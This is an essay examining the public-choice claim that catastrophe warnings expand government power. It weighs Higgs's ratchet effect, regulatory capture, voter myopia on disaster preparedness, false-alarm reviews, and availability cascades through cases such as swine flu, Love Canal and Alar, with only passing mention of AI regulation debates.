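# Do catastrophe warnings expand government power? The public-choice argument, the historical record and the case of advanced AI

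## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

A catastrophe warning is a public claim that a disaster is coming. Scientists, officials or campaigners warn of a famine, an epidemic or an attack, and governments often respond with a tax, a mandate or a new agency before any harm has happened. Some economists and libertarian historians argue that such warnings regularly expand government, whatever the people who issue them intend, and that part of the expansion outlasts the danger. Opponents of AI regulation now make the same argument about warnings that advanced AI could cause a disaster.

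In its strongest form, the claim is that a frightened public accepts taxes, controls and surveillance that it would refuse when calm, and that people who stand to gain from those measures use the opportunity to shape what passes. The same people then defend the measures, so on this account some of the new power remains after the fear has gone. The argument doesn't require anyone to lie, because a sincere warning about a real danger could have the same effect as an invented one. That makes the claim harder to dismiss than the conspiracy theory some readers take it for.

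### From Mencken to Higgs

People usually trace the claim to the journalist and critic H.L. Mencken. In a digression about war and emotion in *In Defense of Women*, he wrote that practical politics has a single aim, "to keep the populace alarmed", and that politicians achieve it with a series of hobgoblins, "most of them imaginary". The remark is generally dated to 1918, when the book first appeared, but it may be slightly later. The wording here is from page 53 of a later printing, copyright 1918 and 1922, and Mencken explained in the introduction to his revised edition that he had added ideas he left out of the original. Other wordings circulate, but the word "most" matters because it allows that some hobgoblins may be real.

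Mencken had the First World War in mind, and complained that modern wars begin by throwing a mob into a panic. By 1926, in *Notes on Democracy*, he had extended the idea to democratic politics in general. He wrote that it consists almost wholly of hunting "bugaboos" and that the statesman is "a mere witch-hunter", in a passage reproduced by the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2018).

That aphorism comes with no mechanism or evidence. Robert Higgs, an American economist and historian best known for *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), tried to supply a mechanism in *The Political Economy of Fear*, an essay that Mises Daily published in May 2005. The philosopher David Hume had taught that all government rests on public opinion, and Higgs argued that public opinion rests on fear. In his account, early rulers relied on conquest and then on priests, who added fear for the soul to fear for the body. Later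 governments promised protection from foreign enemies and domestic disorder, and the welfare state added protection from unemployment, illness, old age and unsafe food.

Private parties join in. Higgs's list includes defence contractors, news channels seeking an audience, police departments, and consultants whose studies always find a looming crisis and recommend more studies. The essay became the opening chapter of *Neither Liberty nor Safety* (Higgs, 2007), under the title "Fear: The Foundation of Every Government's Power".

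Much of Higgs's essay is polemic. He wrote that without popular fear no government could last more than a day, which is hard to test because no population has ever been free of fear. He did not count warnings, or compare those that enlarged government with those that did not. But his claim that "fear is a depreciating asset" does yield a prediction. He argued that each new alarm frightens people less than the one before, and that they come to doubt a threat that fails to arrive, so officials have to renew the fear. During the Cold War, according to Higgs, they did this by announcing or leaking one "gap" after another between American and Soviet forces. Tom Ridge, the former US homeland security secretary, revealed that colleagues had overruled him when he did not want to raise the colour-coded terrorism alert, and said that officials should use that tool "very sparingly". If Higgs is right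 that fear fades, a government power justified by a forecast that fails will need some other support to survive.

### Why some people organise and others do not

That other support comes from public choice, the study of politics that assumes voters, politicians, officials and lobbyists respond to incentives as people do in markets. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock published one of the field's founding works in 1962. The most relevant idea here comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1965 that a few people who each stand to gain a lot from a policy are more likely to organise than the many who each lose a little from it.

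Suppose a safety mandate costs each of 100 million households three dollars a year and brings each of ten manufacturers $10 million a year. The country is $200 million a year worse off, before counting any safety benefit. But each manufacturer gains enough to pay for lobbyists, lawyers and a trade association, while each household loses less than the value of the hour it would take to read the bill. Even a household that cared would do better to leave the fight to others, since if they win it keeps its three dollars whether or not it helped, so only the manufacturers turn up at the hearing. Economists call leaving the fight to others free riding, and it gets worse as the group gets larger.

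The firms need a reason that voters will accept, and a catastrophe warning can provide one. An agency that wants a larger budget is in much the same position. But the asymmetry does not determine which way the organised side will push, because a company that would bear the cost of a new rule is also a concentrated interest and may spend money discrediting the warning.

### Size, scope and authority

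"Government power" covers size, scope and authority, each of which can change without the others. Size is spending and taxes, scope is the range of activities that government tries to influence or control, and authority is what officials may compel or forbid. The division comes from Higgs's reference article *Government Growth*, in which he calls authority "power".

Government spending in seventeen economically advanced countries grew from an average of about 13 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in 1913 to nearly 46 percent in 1996. In the United States it rose from under 8 percent to over 32 percent. But Higgs does not treat spending as a complete measure of government's growth. American firms and individuals spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year complying with rules on pollution, health risks and discrimination, and almost none of that appears in a government budget. Spending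 can also lag behind authority. The Social Security Act of 1935 immediately enlarged the scope and authority of the federal government, but took about two decades to have a major effect on federal spending.

Spending and authority can move in opposite directions. When the United States ended the military draft in 1973, it had to pay volunteers more, so government grew by the usual measure, spending, in the year it stopped forcing young men to serve. Conversely, if every city closed its sewage plant and ordered each household to treat its own waste, government spending would fall while its authority over households grew.

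There is an arithmetical problem too. Higgs points out that government spending enters both the top and the bottom of the ratio to GDP. Hold private output at 100 and let government purchases rise in equal steps of 25. The government share goes from zero to 20 percent, then to 33, 43 and 50. Equal additions to government show up as smaller and smaller increases. (This applies to purchases and salaries. Transfers such as pensions are not themselves part of GDP.)

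These are good reasons to look beyond the budget, but a broader definition makes the claim harder to disprove. In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (2008), a post on History News Network, Higgs complained that fellow economists had read his theory as being only about spending. The legacies he considered most important were institutional and ideological. As an example, he cited Godfrey Hodgson's biography of Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war from 1940 to 1945, which says that war service gave a generation of educated men "a taste for power" that they never lost. That may well be true, and Higgs is right that no statistical series would reveal it. But a defender of the claim who can move from budgets to statutes to attitudes will always find something that grew. A fairer method is to name the power first, as a particular law, agency, tax or order with a date, and then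 trace what became of it.

### The causal chain

The claim is that a warning causes alarm, the alarm leads the public to tolerate or demand action, organised interests shape the resulting law, and the power that law gives government persists.

The whole sequence can be unlikely even if each link is likely, yet writers who find one link convincing tend to assume the rest. If each of the four steps after a warning follows the one before it 80% of the time, the whole sequence completes only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Good evidence that frightened people accept more surveillance would therefore be only weak evidence that the surveillance is still in place ten years later. Governments can also skip a link. Officials may use old statutes to act quietly on a danger the public has barely heard of, in which case public fear did not produce the new power.

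"Tolerates or demands" also covers two different situations. A public has to be alarmed to demand a law, but it will tolerate one if it is merely busy with other things, as the households in the mandate example usually are.

In Higgs's account of crises, alarm expands government only if people also believe that government is the right body to respond. Christopher Coyne explains in *The Legacy of Robert Higgs* that emergency expansion happens because citizens call on government to "do something", which they do only if they already hold a certain view of its role. In *The Research Program of Robert Higgs*, a Mercatus Center article, he writes that the climate of ideas during an emergency may check government instead of enlarging it. Higgs dates the full effect in the United States only from the Progressive Era of the early twentieth century. This conditional account is in slight tension with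 the fear essay, in which fear underlies every ideology that gives a government legitimacy. The conditional account is easier to defend, and it allows for alarms that don't expand government.

### Warnings and events

Most of the classic evidence concerns crises that people could see for themselves, not warnings of future ones. The crises in Higgs's reference article are the two world wars, the Great Depression, and the social turbulence of the 1960s and early 1970s. They produced the pattern he calls the ratchet effect, in which government grows in an emergency and shrinks only part of the way back. New York City's rent controls, for instance, date from the Second World War.

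An army needs food, steel and recruits whether or not civilians are afraid. When government spending and controls rise in wartime, fear and the needs of the war are both possible causes, and their effects are hard to separate. People also have little room to dispute that a danger was real after the event has happened. They can still dispute a forecast, and those who would bear the burden of the response have a motive to do so.

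Predicted catastrophes might instead expand government power more than actual ones do. People notice when a war ends, but a predicted catastrophe can stay five years away indefinitely, so there may never be a clear moment to repeal the powers. Higgs's remarks on depreciation favour the view that forecasts have the weaker effect, since he expects people to lose faith in a threat that does not come true. Both views are plausible, and the record of wars and depressions cannot settle which is right.

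Many cases combine a warning with a harm that has already happened. The terrorism alerts that Ridge found too frequent were warnings, but they followed the attacks of September 2001, and it is difficult to say how much of the public's patience with them came from the forecasts and how much from memories of the attacks. The clearest test cases are powers that a government took before the predicted harm occurred, or where it never occurred.

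### Four questions for each episode

For any such case, four questions separate evidence for the claim from a story that merely resembles it.

1. Was the warning accurate on the evidence of its time?
2. What new power followed, in size, scope or authority?
3. Would that power have come without the warning?
4. Did it lapse?

A warning's accuracy here means how well it fit what people could have known at the time. A reasonable forecast can still fail, sometimes because people acted on it. Mencken's phrase "most of them imaginary" depends on whether the warnings were accurate, but the causal claim does not, since true warnings might expand government as reliably as false ones. Whether any of this bears on the truth of a new warning is a separate question.

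The counterfactual is the hardest of the four, because government grew throughout the twentieth century for reasons that had little to do with forecasts of disaster. Higgs himself notes that factories and railways made it easier for workers and farmers to organise, cities needed sewers and paved streets, and wages paid through business accounts were easier to tax than crops eaten on the farm. Social Security shows the difficulty. The United States adopted it during the Depression, but Bismarck had introduced compulsory old-age insurance in Germany in the 1880s, and most other Western European countries had similar programmes by 1914. The Depression may have influenced when the United States adopted such a programme more than whether it did.

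Other scholars doubt that predation or fear is the main reason government grows. North and Wallis (1982) objected to what they called "a crude predatory theory of the state", in which government only moves wealth from some people to others, and looked for a broader explanation. Klein (2005), in *The People's Romance*, asked why people love government as much as they do. He recalled asking the economist Robert Solow why he disliked school vouchers. Solow replied that the economic reasons all favoured them, but that the army and the public schools had made him an American. Such an attachment could sustain a programme long after people had forgotten the alarm that prompted it.

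The choice of episodes can also decide the result in advance. Higgs reasonably objected that critics rejected his theory for not fitting every country in every period, when he was proposing only a tendency. But if the claim is about a tendency, a list of surviving emergency powers proves little, because even a weak tendency would produce a long list. The count must also include warnings that governments ignored or met with a narrow rule they later withdrew.

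### The claim and the advice

Writers in this tradition usually go beyond cause and effect. According to his publisher's summary of the book, Higgs concludes that misplaced confidence in government leads to "tyranny and diminished security". A reviewer for the Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian organisation, took the lesson to be that people who run to the state for safety give up their liberty in vain, and called the whole business a con job. That verdict adds at least two claims to the causal one: that the new powers are bad, and that they do not work. The advice usually drawn from it, to resist such powers or discount the warnings behind them, is a further step.

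Each addition needs its own evidence. A quarantine law might fit every step of the causal chain, stay in force for thirty years after the epidemic, enrich a few suppliers and still have saved a great many lives. Someone who wants strong regulation could accept the causal claim entirely and use it to decide when to introduce a bill. A legislator who accepts the claim but also believes the warning could, for example, grant the power with a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew it.

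## Who gains from a catastrophe warning, and who loses

Someone who learns of a possible catastrophe can warn about it, keep quiet or deny it. People can benefit from any of these choices, and some who benefit from warning would benefit more from silence or denial. People who distrust catastrophe warnings tend to look only at who benefits from warning, and they find many who do.

### Politicians

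In *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, Higgs (2009) attributes the ratchet effect to opportunists inside and outside government who use an emergency to obtain new agencies, staff, statutes and court rulings. Some of these outlast the emergency.

*Wake Up to the Law of the Ratchet* (Hanke and Higgs, 2001) gives examples of organizations that used crises to gain money or influence. American farm lobbies had sought subsidies for decades before the Great Depression allowed them to win the Agricultural Adjustment Act. During the Second World War, even the Department of the Interior claimed that it was doing "essential war work" and deserved more money and staff. The International Monetary Fund lost its original purpose when the postwar system of fixed exchange rates began to collapse in 1971. The oil crisis gave it a new purpose, and its lending more than doubled in real terms between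 1970 and 1975.

In these cases the trouble had already begun, and Hanke and Higgs did not count the lobbies that tried the same thing and failed. A politician who acts on a forecast takes a bigger risk. Hansen and Tickner describe one who lost in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a new flu strain that resembled the 1918 virus, and one died. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, saying that one ought to "gamble on the side of caution". The epidemic never came, and the press accused the government of incompetence.

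In most years, an elected official would have been safer saying nothing about a possible catastrophe, because few years bring one and any that comes may well fall in a successor's term. Denying the risk can even win votes. According to an Independent Institute review of a book by the Australian politician Andrew Leigh, populist leaders tend to ignore experts' warnings because they see experts as part of the elite they campaign against.

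### Agencies

An agency that raises an alarm may get a larger budget, but fear of blame often influences a regulator more than money does. Suppose a new heart drug would save 1,000 people each year and kill 50 others through a side effect. If the regulator approves it, the 50 victims can be identified, their families can sue, and a legislative committee will want to know who signed the approval. If the regulator refuses, 1,000 people die of heart disease, and nobody can tell which patients the drug would have saved. An official who wants only to avoid blame will therefore refuse, and 950 more people will die each year than if the drug were available.

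Food irradiation may be a real case. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved no new uses of it between the late 1960s and the early 1980s. Later reviews by the World Health Organization and others found irradiated food safe to eat. One estimate put American losses from food-borne disease at up to $5.3 billion a year, though Hansen and Tickner point out that cleaner factories might have prevented much of the same illness. People who got food poisoning in 1975 had no way of knowing that the FDA might be to blame.

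Caution can also affect how agencies calculate risk. A Mercatus Center paper argues that agencies build policy choices into risk assessments that look purely scientific, which distorts their estimates of a rule's benefits.

But officials lean towards caution mainly when firms need permission to sell a product. If the product is already on the market, the agency has to start a dispute with the industry to restrict it. David Ozonoff and Leslie Boden, whose 1987 work Hansen and Tickner cite, gave reasons why agencies prefer not to respond to evidence of harm. Once an agency admits there is a problem, the public expects it to act and may ask why it did not act earlier. The remedy often conflicts with economic development, and the industry may accuse the agency of creating hysteria.

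The swine flu vaccination programme of 1976 was a precaution that harmed some of the people it was meant to protect. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths, and vaccinated people were several times more likely to develop it. The government suspended the programme after vaccinating about 40 million people, and more than 4,100 lawsuits followed. An official who remembered that might well wait for more evidence the next time. Officials avoid mistakes whose victims people can identify, and sometimes they do so by not acting.

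### Experts, campaigners and journalists

A warning can bring an expert research money and a seat on the committee that decides what to do. Dissent from an official warning brings little reward. In 1976 one member of the government's vaccine advisory committee suggested making the swine flu vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The committee never really discussed the idea. When President Ford consulted the country's leading flu specialists, they voted unanimously to go ahead, although many of them thought he had already decided.

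Experts who work for the maker of a hazard have the opposite incentive. People with a vested interest in a technology conduct many of its risk assessments. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argues that they typically underestimate the danger, partly because they assume that any hazard they have not identified poses no risk.

Campaign groups depend on public concern, so a group that finds the danger it warns about was overstated has little to gain by announcing it. In *Availability Cascades*, Kuran and Sunstein call activists who try to spread alarm about a risk "availability entrepreneurs", though they accept that such campaigns sometimes do good.

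News organisations compete for audiences, and danger attracts viewers and readers, but they won't necessarily publicise every warning. A flood rescue makes better television than a drainage budget, and political scientists and economists who study disaster spending suspect that this is one reason voters hear so little about prevention. News organisations also cover precautions that go wrong, as they did with the Ford administration's swine flu vaccination programme in 1976.

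### Firms that want the rule

George Stigler gave the best-known account of what business wants from regulators in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Economists now call this regulatory capture, a phrase he did not use in the article. He listed four favours an industry may seek: cash, barriers to new competitors, restrictions on rival products (or help for products that go with its own), and fixed prices. Firms often prefer keeping out competitors to receiving cash, because they would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer it attracted.

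In one of Stigler's examples, the United States justified quotas on oil imports with a warning of sorts, that it would need a domestic supply in a war. He estimated that the quotas cost $5 billion a year or more. He argued that if defence were the real aim, a tariff would have served it at lower cost and left the money with the Treasury. The quotas gave the money to refiners, who did not have to share it with new entrants.

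His statistical evidence was thinner. In the early 1930s, American states set stricter weight limits for trucks where railway journeys were short and trucks competed most with trains. Stigler took this as a sign of the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, offer another explanation: thinly populated states have longer rail journeys and fewer people whom heavy trucks could endanger. They add that within a few years of the article the United States deregulated airlines and trucking, and that industry opposed much of the new environmental regulation. So "as a rule" is too strong. Stigler's theory is more useful as a reason to check who would benefit from a particular rule than as a forecast that the industry always wins.

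The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how a self-interested group can use a principled group's arguments as cover. Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported the same bans because they shut their legal competitors for a day. The two groups did not need to meet. A politician could justify the ban with the Baptists' reasons while privately accepting the bootleggers' money.

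When a catastrophe warning leads to a rule, the people who issued the warning are the Baptists. They may be sincere, and right. The bootleggers' influence would show in the rule's details, since bootleggers want a ban on shops selling liquor but no extra police looking for stills. In 1976 two congressmen suggested that the swine flu programme might bring vaccine makers huge profits. People have since told similar stories about DuPont and the treaty to protect the ozone layer, and about AI companies that ask for regulation.

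A safety rule can also keep out competitors by being expensive. If a rule costs every firm $10 million a year in tests, audits and lawyers, a firm with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on the rule, while a firm with $50 million spends 20%. If both normally keep a tenth of revenue as profit, the large firm loses 1% of its profit, while the small firm goes from a $5 million profit to a $5 million loss and probably closes. If the large firm then picks up the customers of two such rivals, the extra $100 million in sales earns it $10 million in profit, which covers what it spends on the rule.

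Sam Peltzman, another economist of regulation, gives two examples of this in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and the cost of complying with the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many small banks to close.

But the arithmetic holds only if the cost is fixed. If the rule requires an inspection of every factory, a large firm pays more because it has more factories. Legislators can also exempt small firms. Stigler noted that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily oil use and the largest 3.8%. A firm may also gain from a rule it never asked for.

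### Voters who reward the rescue

If warnings reliably helped politicians, governments should be eager to prepare for disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward them for it. They compared the vote in more than 3,000 counties at the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters in the three years before each election. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. They also compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings and disaster damage.

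Healy and Malhotra found that raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote in a county, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. They detected no gain from preparedness spending. Relief won votes only when it went to individuals as direct payments, not as grants for clearing a town's debris. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

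They then estimated the value of preparedness. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles cost $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.1%, or $49.4 million, a return of a little over $7 per dollar within a single cycle. They put the total return at about $15 per dollar after counting later years and allowing for interest and for flood defences wearing out.

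These are rough figures. The standard error on the main estimate implies a 95% range of about $1.60 to $13 for the single-cycle return. The estimate is also an average, and if governments build the most urgent defences first, further spending will do less good than past spending. But prevention paid for itself even at the low end of that range.

A case from California illustrates the same point. In January 2005 experts described the poor state of the levees in the Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb". Large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006 Californians approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, with 64% in favour. In New Orleans, concern soon faded. Late in 2006, 30% of residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2% of voters named flood protection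 as their top concern. The second question was narrower, but the drop was very large.

Not everyone accepts that voters are so short-sighted. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) argue that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. A study described in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) links opposition to a lack of information, not a lack of experience with disasters. Healy and Malhotra also found tentative evidence that preparedness can win votes if people notice it. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave grants to 57 communities and involved local businesses and leaders. Relative to 1996, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9% better in those communities in 2000 than elsewhere, although the communities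 may have differed in other ways.

Voters who are indifferent to levees might still accept other kinds of precaution. Flood control makes government larger but hardly affects its authority. Healy and Malhotra themselves contrast it with airport security, which every passenger sees and on which the government spent heavily after September 2001.

In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) argues that people and governments neglect catastrophes that nobody has lived through. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can remember an example, and these have none. Their concern also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of possible victims. The law is a weak deterrent too, because a company can't pay damages larger than everything it owns. Wiener therefore expects experts to worry about such risks more than the public does, the reverse of the usual pattern with familiar dangers.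 He thinks the best argument for early precaution is that a society can't learn from experience with such an event, but he warns that a careless precaution may itself create a catastrophic risk.

### Firms that pay for doubt

The makers of a hazard are often a small group with a lot to lose, so by Olson's reasoning they should organise well. Suppose a product earns its makers $200 million a year, and they can spend $5 million on friendly studies and expert witnesses. If that gives them even a one-in-ten chance of delaying a ban by a year, the expected gain is $20 million. They can delay a ban by prolonging the argument about safety, without proving the product safe.

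In the famous case of tobacco, someone at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product," five years after the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Hansen and Tickner report that the practice extended beyond tobacco. They cite leaked documents and other sources according to which some companies recruited reputable scientists, media experts and politicians ready to dispute any hazard linked to their products, whether or not it was real.

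This makes false alarms harder to count, because some of the people who call a warning false have a financial reason to say so.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In a review for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner searched books, articles and websites and interviewed experts to find cases in which someone claimed that governments had regulated a health or environmental risk that did not exist. They found 88. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk was not there.

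| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Besides swine flu, the genuine false alarms were a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, the FDA's reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn because of a crop disease that did much less damage than officials feared. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed hazards.

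The review cannot support that comparison. Its 88 cases are complaints, most of them from a handful of critics, rather than a sample of warnings or regulations. The 4 in 88 therefore measures how often those critics were right by Hansen and Tickner's standard. The review also has no matching count of missed alarms. The agency published it in a series mainly about warnings that governments had ignored, and only five of the series' 34 case studies describe precautionary action.

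The standard is also lopsided because evidence that something is harmless is hard to get. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. A false alarm can therefore stay in the "uncertain" row for decades. If all 32 uncertain cases turned out to be harmless and regulated, the share of genuine false alarms would rise from about 5% to 41%.

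Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria for a "real risk" in an earlier version of the work treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts and treated disputed statistical associations as proof of causation. Some entries on the list of real risks support his criticism, such as monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer that the FDA classes as generally recognised as safe. The categories also do not distinguish real risks that are large enough to justify a rule from those that are too small. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that their sorting was partly subjective and that other researchers might have divided the cases differently.

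The review is still useful against the looser claim that most famous scares were imaginary, because critics' lists of false alarms included acid rain, asbestos in schools and the thinning of the ozone layer. In eleven cases, public alarm led to no new regulation. For example, large numbers of British parents turned away from the MMR vaccine, but health agencies went on recommending it.

### Too many warnings, or too few

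Public choice theory predicts too many warnings when a small group would profit from the response, everyone else shares the cost, and a false alarm has no identifiable victims. Drug approval is close to this case. The theory predicts too few warnings when a small group profits from the hazard and the people in danger are scattered, unaware or not yet born, as with tobacco in the 1960s. This is especially so if the benefits of prevention would come after the next election. The theory gives no clear answer when there are rich firms on both sides, such as one that sells the dangerous product and another that sells the substitute.

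The balance can also shift without any change in the danger. California's levees were about as weak in 2004 as in 2006, but voters would pay to repair them only after Katrina. So governments may do too little before a disaster and too much just after it, when anyone with a plan can present it as a response to the emergency. If a kind of catastrophe has never happened, governments have had no aftermath in which to correct their early neglect.

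Public choice can explain both too many warnings and too few, so it will fit almost any history unless the analyst works out the incentives before looking at the result. That means asking who would lose from the proposed rule as well as who would gain. If the losers would be few and well organised, the theory gives a reason to expect that they fought the warning and that the public heard a weaker version of it.

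## How alarm spreads and whether it makes people accept more government power

In 1978 the families living beside a chemical dump at Love Canal, New York, had little money and no organisation. Within two and a half years they had won two presidential emergency declarations, and Congress had passed a $1.6 billion law. By Olson's reasoning, the chemical industry should have beaten them easily. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how a weaker side can win such a fight by starting a process in which frightened people frighten others, until opposing them is risky.

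They call the process an availability cascade. "Availability" refers to the habit, which Wiener also described, of judging a danger by how easily an example comes to mind. A person can do that alone, but a cascade also requires people to learn from one another and to care what others think of them.

### How a cascade works

Few people can interpret a soil test, so most rely on what others seem to believe. In a simple version of the economists' model behind this idea, a thousand residents take turns saying whether a dump is safe or dangerous. The dump is in fact safe, and each resident has a private hint that is right 70% of the time. The first two follow their hints. If both say "dangerous", a third resident whose hint points to "safe" is outnumbered two to one and sensibly agrees with them. Everyone after that does the same, because the third resident would have said "dangerous" with either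 hint, so that answer adds no information. If the first two disagree, their statements cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair.

Both members of a pair are wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both are right 49% of the time. The community therefore ends up wrongly alarmed in 9 cases out of 58, or about 16%, however many residents it has. A secret ballot of the same thousand people would almost never be wrong. If the dump is dangerous, the same arithmetic applies and about 16% of communities end up wrongly calm.

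A consensus of this kind rests on very few people's information, so one credible report could overturn it. Concern for reputation makes it more stable, because people who doubt the danger may keep quiet, or even join in, to avoid looking callous or stupid. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines matched a fourth. When actors in the room had all given the same obviously wrong answer, about a third of the participants' answers were wrong. Errors fell sharply when a single actor disagreed with the others.

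The two motives reinforce each other. If a doubter stays silent, the next person hears only alarm and takes it as evidence. Officials may exaggerate their concern to pre-empt criticism, which Kuran and Sunstein call reputational insurance. The remaining sceptics have to justify themselves at length, while people who agree with the majority do not.

Availability entrepreneurs, the activists who try to start cascades, appeal to both motives. They publicise a vivid case, repeat it, and make disagreement look shameful. Many believe what they say, partly because their friends believe it too. Businesses use these tactics too. For example, companies that want limits on lawsuits publicise the most outrageous damages awards.

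Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and prominent opponent of AI regulation, has called availability cascades the most important idea he has come across in 20 years. His post opens with Mencken's line about hobgoblins. But the theory also covers false reassurance. People who think global warming is serious may say nothing where raising the subject would mark them as fanatics, and Kuran and Sunstein credit availability entrepreneurs with sometimes breaking such silences.

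### Love Canal

Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company put more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste into Love Canal, an abandoned waterway. It covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for $1. The site became a school and a playground, with houses along the edge. The canal overflowed in 1976 after several wet years, and tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements. Early in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed the finding but said the levels were not threatening.

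That June a housewife named Lois Gibbs read alarming stories in the local paper and began going door to door with a petition. She became president of the homeowners' association and was very good at getting attention. The group once took a child's coffin and an adult's coffin to the state capitol, which Gibbs later described as "a way of keeping us in the news".

In August the state health commissioner declared an emergency and proposed moving out pregnant women and children under two. The proposal alarmed the residents it left out. Gibbs asked what the dump would do to the rest of them if it could hurt a toddler. Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families, and President Jimmy Carter declared a federal emergency.

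Within days scientists were suggesting that the danger had been overstated, and Carey and some other officials toned down their statements. This made little difference, because by then anyone who questioned the evidence risked being called an accomplice to a cover-up. In May 1980 the *New York Times* reported on its front page that a leaked study had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. Scientists later discredited the study. A panel that Carey appointed endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but this made no difference either. Also in May, residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of about 700 more families.

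Congress passed the Superfund law that December. It increased all three kinds of government power. It provided $1.6 billion over five years, made cleaning up old dumps a federal responsibility, and allowed the EPA to make companies pay for waste they had buried decades earlier. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to the program.

It is less clear how much of this came from the alarm. The EPA was already drafting an ambitious law on abandoned dumps before the publicity of 1978. Kuran and Sunstein consider the publicity crucial to the law's passage, and polls at the time found that 80% of Americans favoured prompt federal action. But the agency's draft suggests that, without the publicity, Congress might still have passed a similar, perhaps smaller, law a few years later.

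Critics of this account object that the hazard was real. Nobody disputes that the waste was there, and Hooker's parent company eventually agreed to pay $20 million to residents and far more to the state and federal governments. These settlements are weak evidence of harm to health, since companies also settle to end lawsuits. Kuran and Sunstein relied heavily on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, a well-known sceptic about environmental scares. They claimed only that nobody had proved a significant risk, and cited follow-up studies that found no abnormal health trends.

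Studies of one neighbourhood can easily miss a real effect, though. Among 3,000 people, a disease that normally strikes one in 1,000 would produce about three cases. If the chemicals doubled the rate, there would be about six, but roughly one in twelve ordinary neighbourhoods of that size would have six or more by chance. A later study by New York's health department did find more premature births than expected among children born at Love Canal before the evacuation. The residents probably feared much more harm than the evidence supported, but Love Canal is a poor example of a hobgoblin. Their alarm wasn't only about the future either, since many believed that the chemicals were already making their children ill.

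Alarm can also drive a product off the market without a new law. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, would give cancer to one in 4,200 of the preschool children exposed to it. The television programme *60 Minutes* presented the story in front of an apple with a skull and crossbones. The EPA estimated the risk at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000, but shoppers had stopped buying apples before it announced the first figure. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar from the American market before the EPA could ban it.

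### When the experts disagree

The Alar estimates differed by a factor of up to sixty, and a parent had no easy way to choose between them. In 1997 the economist Kip Viscusi published an experiment in which respondents received two conflicting estimates of an environmental risk, one from government and one from industry. They showed what Viscusi called an alarmist reaction, putting far more weight on the higher figure whichever source it came from. Someone who trusted both sources equally would have settled somewhere near the middle.

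If one expert puts a risk at 100 in a million and another puts it at 300, an even-handed reader would estimate 200, but an alarmist reader, who gives more weight to the higher figure, might estimate 270. A second opinion meant to calm people could therefore have very little effect.

In *Communication of ambiguous risk information*, a study of 646 people, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991) found that people perceived more risk when the information was more ambiguous and when they read the unfavourable evidence last, even if the order meant nothing. In *Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence*, the same researchers (1999) reported that people leaned towards the high estimate particularly when experts disagreed. Smokers did so less than non-smokers, possibly because they already live with a large risk or have had practice at discounting bad news.

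A company that funds a reassuring study to create doubt about a danger may delay a regulator, who needs proof, but it may also make the public more worried, because people hear that scientists disagree.

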